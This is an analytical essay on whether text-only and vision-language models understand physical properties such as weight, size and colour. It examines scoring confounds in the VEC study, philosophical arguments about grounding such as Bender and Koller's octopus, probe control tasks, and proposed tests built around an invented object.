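Anyone with the data and an OPT model could test the hypothesis by counting the labels and how often OPT gives each adjective the higher probability. A better test of OPT would compare "the toaster is heavier than the spoon" with "the spoon is heavier than the toaster". Both sentences contain the same words, so a preference for one adjective could not determine the answer. Another remedy would be to divide out each adjective's prior probability, as Holtzman and colleagues did for answer words. Li and colleagues made a correction of this kind for the BERT-style models but do not describe one for OPT.

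LLaMA models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and versions of them with further training, scored between 52.5% and 56.9% on mass by the same method, so the method does not always give 50%.

### How the scoring favours CLIP

CLIP cannot give the probability of a sentence, so Li and colleagues compared lists of numbers that represent short phrases. To find the heavier of two objects, they represented "a photo of a toaster" as o₁, "a photo of a wooden spoon" as o₂ and "a photo of a heavy object" as a. The toaster counts as heavier if

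cos(o₁, a) > cos(o₂, a).

The CLIP test changes only the object between the two sides, whereas the OPT test changes only the adjective. A general preference for "heavy" over "light" would therefore cancel out for CLIP but could decide all of OPT's answers. This may explain some of the 17-point difference on mass between the caption-trained models.

Li and colleagues also scored the ordinary BERT models with the method they used for CLIP. On size, BERT-base rose from 49.9% to 66.1%, slightly above the larger of the two original CLIP models (64.0%), although BERT was not trained on pictures. On mass, BERT-base rose only from 50.4% to 52.3% and BERT-large from 50.0% to 57.9%, while the larger CLIP model scored 73.2%. The scoring method can make a large difference, but it does not seem to account for all of CLIP's advantage on mass. Li and colleagues did not report OPT's results with this method.

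CLIP had a further advantage, because Li and colleagues reported its results with whichever adjective worked best. The choice of adjective mattered, since their CLIP search of a picture collection for "a photo of a hard object" mostly returned difficult study materials, and "light-weight" brought up light bulbs and pale colours. Using the better adjective is reasonable for finding out what CLIP has learned, but choosing it from the test results raises the score.

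The large number of items also makes the results look more certain than they are. With any one wording, CLIP's method effectively ranks all the objects from lightest to heaviest, so one misplaced object affects every pair that includes it. The 1,016 hardness items involve only 25 objects. Random rankings of 25 objects would average 50% over all the pairs, but a single ranking would typically score about seven points above or below that. For mass, where every pair differs by more than a pound, the typical error is probably closer to ten points. The caption-trained CLIP's scores of 62.2% and 67.5% are above chance by less than twice the typical error. Its above-chance results on all three properties are better evidence together than any single score. BLIP, another model trained on captioned images, also provides better evidence, because its 83.9% on mass is too high to be a lucky ranking.

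The text-only models improved with some training on the task. After sixteen solved examples, BERT-base and BERT-large scored about 65% on mass, almost as high as the caption-trained CLIP scored with none. The examples may have helped the models use what they had already learned. But sixteen comparisons can mention up to 32 of the 56 objects in the mass set, so the models could also have learned from the examples themselves that, for instance, the drill is usually the heavier object.

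Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the difference in scoring. They trained the OPT-style model on the captions again, this time also pushing its internal states to resemble those of the larger CLIP, and scored it by sentence probabilities both times. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 54.3% on mass, from 57.7% to 60.8% on temperature and from 50.0% to 52.9% on hardness. The gain on mass, however, is smaller than the variation between wordings, and using the smaller CLIP instead produced almost no gain on average. Some information from pictures may have reached the text model, though much less than the 17-point difference suggests.

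In Li and colleagues' comparison with three volunteers, the larger CLIP was 18.5 points behind the volunteers on mass, temperature and hardness. This contradicts their abstract, which describes CLIP and BLIP as having a human-level understanding of these properties.

### Newer models with the same starting point

A more recent study found that pictures made much less difference. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared text-only models with vision-language models that other developers had built from them. Both kinds answered 1,400 written multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Neither received pictures during the test, and both were scored the same way.

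| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language model built from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 points, on a test where guessing gives 25% and people scored 86%. Even this small gain may not come from the pictures, because the vision-language models had also received further training on text. Mistral gained only on questions about sight, and its score on the other senses fell from 71.9% to 70.0%.

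This result contradicts VEC less directly than it may seem to. Many of the questions about sight require the model to work out how a shape would look when rotated, such as the digit 7 turned by 45 degrees, and photographs with captions may be little help with that. Li and colleagues' text-only models were also trained only on captions, while Qwen2 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which may contain much of what photographs would show about rough fruit. Pictures could therefore help a model trained on little text but add almost nothing to one trained on a great deal. Neither study tested this, which would require adding the same pictures to models trained on different amounts of text.

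Yang and colleagues also tested whether models represent a word such as "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". BERT got 72.2% of these comparisons right, and VisualBERT, a version of BERT also trained on pictures, got 64.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute many of the errors to words that are rare or have similar spellings. Word frequency can therefore affect how a model represents the adjectives in a test as well as the names of the objects, and training on pictures did not remove that effect.

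## Whether passing the controls shows grounded understanding

A model passes every control if it picks the heavier object when that object has the rarer name, when the question changes order or direction, and when the objects have invented names. Word frequency could not explain these answers, but people could still disagree about whether the model understands weight. This is partly because "grounding" has several meanings, and a model can be grounded in one sense but not in another.

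### Three senses of grounding

Causal grounding is contact with things through the senses or action. Someone who has carried a toaster has had causal contact with its weight.

A model has structural grounding for a property if its internal states mirror the property's structure. Weights run from light to heavy, so the internal states of a model with structural grounding for weight place a feather, a toaster and a piano in that order.

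Inferential grounding is reliable use of the property in new inferences, for example working out that a toaster would tear a wet paper bag.

Contact with a physical quantity and the ability to reason about it can occur separately. A bathroom scale responds to weight but makes no inferences from it, and a physics student can calculate with the mass of an electron without ever having felt one.

| Sense | Where to look for it | Controls that bear on it |
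|---|---|---|
| Causal | How the model was built and what it receives | None directly; training on the same captions with and without pictures measures what contact adds |
| Structural | The model's internal states | None of the controls on questions; this needs the methods described below |
| Inferential | The model's answers | Balanced pairs and reversed questions rule out shortcuts; reversed contexts and invented names require a new inference |

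Causal grounding is a fact about a model's history, so no test score can establish it. A model might answer every question about weight correctly after receiving only text, or get them all wrong despite having a camera.

### The sceptical argument and the octopus

A common argument against grounded understanding has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model receives only text.
2. Text statistics misstate the world.
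3. Therefore the model's answers reflect text and not the world.

The best-known defence of the conclusion comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey about something outside language, and understanding as recovering the intent behind an expression. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intents.

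They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages. But when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

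Bender and Koller's argument would apply even if A and B wrote only accurate and perfectly representative messages, so evidence that models overcome reporting bias does not rebut it.

The story combines two failures, though. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects because it has had no causal contact with coconuts. It also could not advise someone on using sticks against a bear, which is a failure of inference. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat assistants give sensible advice, but they have learned from many accounts of bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. The amount of text clearly matters for inference, even if, as Bender and Koller hold, it makes no difference to whether a system learns meaning as they define it.

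### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, the view that a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts. They reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on the stamps a person has seen, since people can imagine one made of glass or one larger than a house. Such an object would still be a stamp because of its relation to payment and letters: someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

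One of their examples is a physical property. The equation

f = m × a

relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them. Few people can say what mass ultimately is, but they can still think meaningfully about the equation.

The reply works better for stamps than for weight, because part of what people mean by "heavy" is how it feels to lift something. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts and that the octopus lacks some parts of a concept, such as physical appearance. But much of the role of weight is relational. Heavy things bend shelves, sink in mud and cost more to post. Text describes these relations, and most tests of physical knowledge cover them.

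Another reply is that people can refer to things they have never encountered. They can refer to the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community that uses the name for it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer in a similar way, through the history of the text it learned from. "Toaster" would then refer to toasters because people who had used toasters wrote about them. This would give the model a kind of indirect causal grounding, but no knowledge of weight. Someone who overhears the name "Peano" can refer to him by asking who Peano was, while knowing nothing else about him.

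Researchers have not settled whether passing the controls shows grounded understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Whether text misstates the world

The premise that text statistics misstate the world is true of simple counts, such as those for "green banana". But a model could still infer accurate information from text, because reporting bias is partly predictable. Writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual, so a model that has learned this habit could treat "green banana" as a sign that bananas are usually some other colour.

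Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements, just as human concepts produced the text. They also cite a mathematical result that a series of measurements along just one dimension is enough to reconstruct the geometry of some systems with several dimensions. This shows that it is hard to say in advance what a learner can recover from text, but only tests can establish whether text contains enough information to recover the weights of household objects.

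The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. The largest GPT-3 named the right colour for many objects whose most frequent colour word is wrong, so a model can learn from misleading text and still answer correctly. The conclusion also requires text and the world to be alternatives, but what people write depends on what the world is like. If bananas were blue, people would have written about them differently and a model would have learned different answers. But this dependence is not enough for knowledge, since Mount Everest's fame also depends on its height.

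### Why a probe needs a control task

If meaning lies in how concepts relate, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find it. They often use a probe, a small program trained to predict a property from those states. For example, a probe might take a model's internal state for an object's name and predict whether the object is heavy or light. If it succeeds, the states may contain information about weight. But the probe may also have learned the answers itself from its training examples.

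Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb, from the states of an older language model called ELMo. They then made a control task by giving every word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. The useful measure is the difference between the two scores:

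selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn complicated patterns, scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The first probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labels.

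*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label in the control task never changes, so pure memorisation is the best strategy there but a poor one for the real task. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as a baseline for probes.

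A control task with random labels does not rule out word frequency, the most important confound for physical properties. If the heavy objects in a study mostly have common names, a probe could predict weight from how common each name is. It would do badly on random labels, which are unrelated to frequency, so its selectivity would be high even if the model's states contained nothing about weight. Researchers would also need to test the probe on conflicting pairs, in which the heavier object has the rarer name.

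Even a sound probe shows only that a model's internal states contain the information. *Probing Language Models for Contextual Scale Understanding* (Vedantam, 2023) found that larger models' internal states conveyed the sizes of objects more accurately, but that the larger models did no better than smaller ones at predictions in context.

### Colour words and the way colours look

Colour is a good test of structural grounding because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. In a system called CIELAB, each colour is a point with three coordinates, for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. The farther apart two points are, the more different the colours look.

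In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the internal states of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models that learned only from text. They used 330 colour samples that 51 Americans had named and kept the 18 most common colour words.

Their first method measures, for every pair of colour words, how similar the model's representations are and how similar the colours look, then correlates the two sets of similarities. When the words appeared in simple sentences such as "I have a red skirt", BERT's best layer reached a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would mean that the pairs rank in the same order on both measures. Shuffling the colours removed the effect, so the match is real but weak. Simpler statistics did almost as well, with fastText word embeddings reaching 0.23 and the best list of PMI values 0.17.

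The second method gave much higher figures. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each sample's position in CIELAB, and compared it with a control task that swapped the samples' positions at random. The probe's selectivity, here the share of variance explained in the real task minus the share explained in the control, was 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. It was also between 0.70 and 0.72 for the PMI lists and fastText.

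The design of the probe may explain why these figures are so close. Each sample's representation x was an average of the colour words people had used for it:

x = Σ p(w) e(w)

Here p(w) is the share of people's answers that were the word w, and e(w) is the model's representation of that word. Two similar shades of teal get similar mixtures of "blue" and "green", so the p(w) already contain a lot of information about how the samples look. The probe only has to find a suitable position for each of 18 words. Each e(w) has hundreds of numbers, so the probe could probably do this even if those numbers were random. Swapping the samples would not reveal this, because it also breaks the link between the samples and people's names for them. Replacing each word's representation with random numbers would be a better control.

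The direct comparison is therefore the more convincing result. Simple co-occurrence statistics nearly match BERT, which counts against the sceptical argument because it means the statistics themselves reflect something of how colours look. They do so unevenly, as Abdou and colleagues found a weaker match for colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death".

### Learning a new map from a few examples

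If a model has the right structure, showing it where a few words belong should help it place the rest. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. In the colour test, the prompt gave 63 names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour. Six were basic colours, and the rest came from one region, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colours from other regions. In the direction tests, a 1 in a grid of zeros marked a position, and a model that had seen examples of "north" and "east" had to name positions in the south and west.

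GPT-3 might have memorised RGB codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space. "Red" then had the wrong code, but its relations to the other colours stayed the same. Someone who is told that east is north can infer that west is south, and a model that uses the relations between colours should adapt in the same way. In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations.

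| GPT-3's accuracy on new words | True positions | Rotated | Random | Guessing among the words in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Spatial terms (left, up and so on) | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |

Rotation made almost no difference, so memorised codes cannot explain the results. The largest GPT-2 scored between 9% and 14% in both the true and rotated versions.

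A model could have scored on the colour task by copying the name of the example with the closest numbers, which would work just as well after rotation. Blue was always among the examples, and an answer counted as correct if it matched part of the name, so "blue" was accepted for "navy blue". Patel and Pavlick report lower scores but the same trends when they required the exact name. The compass results are stronger evidence because the prompt never showed the words the model had to produce. Guessing by elimination is unlikely to explain them, since it would have worked equally well with random positions, where GPT-3 scored only 8%.

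These "worlds" consisted of text, as Patel and Pavlick acknowledge, so GPT-3 connected words with numbers rather than with visual input. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo and colleagues, 2022) used real images. It left a text-only model unchanged and trained a single linear formula to convert an image model's representations into input for the text model, with competitive results. Such a simple formula could hardly work if the two models organised their representations in entirely different ways.

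### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Colours and directions have a simple structure, and text may convey other properties less well. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words that people had rated in the same way. Some ratings covered emotion, size or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others covered how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with each part of the body.

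Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group of questions, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. Those six comparisons for the senses and actions all involved GPT-4.

The study's title could mislead a reader interested in physical properties, because the study classifies size as "non-sensorimotor". GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, gave answers about size that matched individual people's answers slightly more closely than people's answers matched each other. The study did not cover weight or hardness.

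Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images made a difference. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Google's Gemini with PaLM, because the newer model in each pair had learned from images as well as text. The newer models improved most on the questions most closely related to vision. How closely a question was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26% for Google's.

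Images may not be the cause, since the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways that the companies have not disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. Training on the same captions with and without pictures, as Li and colleagues did, better isolates the effect of images.

These ratings are also an indirect measure of grounding. Someone born without a sense of smell could correctly rate how much people experience a flower by smelling it, because the question tests knowledge of human experience. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from what "you" experience to what human beings experience.

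### When a model infers size from verbs

Hardly anyone writes that a suitcase is larger than a coin, but people do write about packing suitcases and sitting on them, and about pocketing coins and swallowing them. A model might learn from these verbs that suitcases are larger.

There is a good case for calling this knowledge. People pocket coins and not suitcases because of their sizes, so the verbs are evidence of size. The model has used that evidence much as a person would when reading about an unfamiliar object, and has reached a conclusion that the text never states. People may learn in a similar way. *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World* (Shi, 2021) describes a study in which people blind from birth put animals in almost the same order of size as sighted people did. It also reports that T5's judgements of animals' size, weight and shape, though not colour, agreed closely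 with people's. Touch might have helped the blind participants, but T5 learned only from text.

The argument for calling it association is that the model may have learned only that words that follow "pocket" tend to go with "small", without connecting "small" to what fits inside what. People also write about pocketing large profits, where "large" doesn't describe physical size. And a model can learn which verbs go with an object without inferring the object's properties from them. Forbes and colleagues found that BERT was good at matching objects with actions but poor at matching actions with properties, which is the step needed to infer size from "pocket".

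A test could distinguish grounded understanding from learned word associations by using an invented object and keeping the verb the same while changing what the situation implies about the object's size.

| What the model reads | Answer from the verb alone | Answer from size |
|---|---|---|
| A girl pockets a trelk. | Small | Small |
| A girl tries to pocket a trelk, but only one corner goes in. | Small | Larger than the pocket |
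| A giant pockets a trelk with a family asleep upstairs. | Small | As large as a house |

A model could still get the right answers through a more elaborate association, since "upstairs" often appears in text about houses. The follow-up questions should avoid words like "large" and ask, for example, whether the trelk would fit through a letterbox or how many would fill a bath.

The test should also separate size from related properties. Shi points out that a model might associate some objects with "more" of everything. A balloon is larger than an apple but lighter, so a model that does this will get one of the two comparisons wrong. When Shi controlled for weight in this way, the results suggested that T5's judgements of size might depend on its judgements of weight.

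Researchers could also change the model's internal state by finding a direction that seems to represent size and shifting the model's representation of the trelk along it. If the direction does represent size, the answers about letterboxes and baths should change together, while answers about the trelk's colour should stay the same. If only the choice between "large" and "small" changes, the direction probably represents a preference between those two words.

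If a model passed all of these tests, the claim that its answers are only "association" would no longer predict any mistakes. It would be more accurate to say that the model had learned about size from text. A sceptic who requires causal grounding could still disagree, and the model's answers could not settle the matter.

### Models that receive more than text

The premise that a model receives only text is now false for many leading models, such as Google's Gemini models. Bender and Koller accepted from the start that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with suitable data about the world, though they argued that photographs with no connection to the text would not help it learn what words mean. Captions provide such a connection. Even chat models without images usually learn from ratings of their answers by people, who draw on their own experience of the world.

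Images show colour more directly than weight. Robot-control models, like those in Xu's 2026 study, get more direct information about weight because they also learn from recorded movements.

Even with contact of this kind, a model may not use what it has learned as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all accept images. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch and emotion, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, close to the estimated maximum of 0.89. The models also listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the replies into types, such as physical experiences, emotions and word associations, and compared how often models and people gave each type for each word.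 The best correlation was only 0.37, where the maximum was about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did.

This gap concerns abstract words, so it may not extend to concrete ones such as "toaster". But it shows that a model can rate words much as people do when asked about a kind of experience, yet not draw on that experience as people do when it chooses what to list. Larger models gave more human-like ratings but not reliably more human-like lists.

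Tools change the premise in a different way. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn what the programs do, because its training data would not show them running. A model that can run a program and read the output gets that missing information. A web search, by contrast, mostly returns more text, although a shop's page may state a toaster's weight when ordinary writing does not. If the model can read a kitchen scale, the number it receives comes from weighing the toaster, even though it arrives as text.

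A reading from a scale gives the model causal contact with one toaster for one answer. Unless the reading also becomes part of its training, the model learns nothing lasting about toasters and may be just as wrong as before without the scale. A test of what a model has learned about physical properties therefore has to switch off its tools, or report results with and without them.
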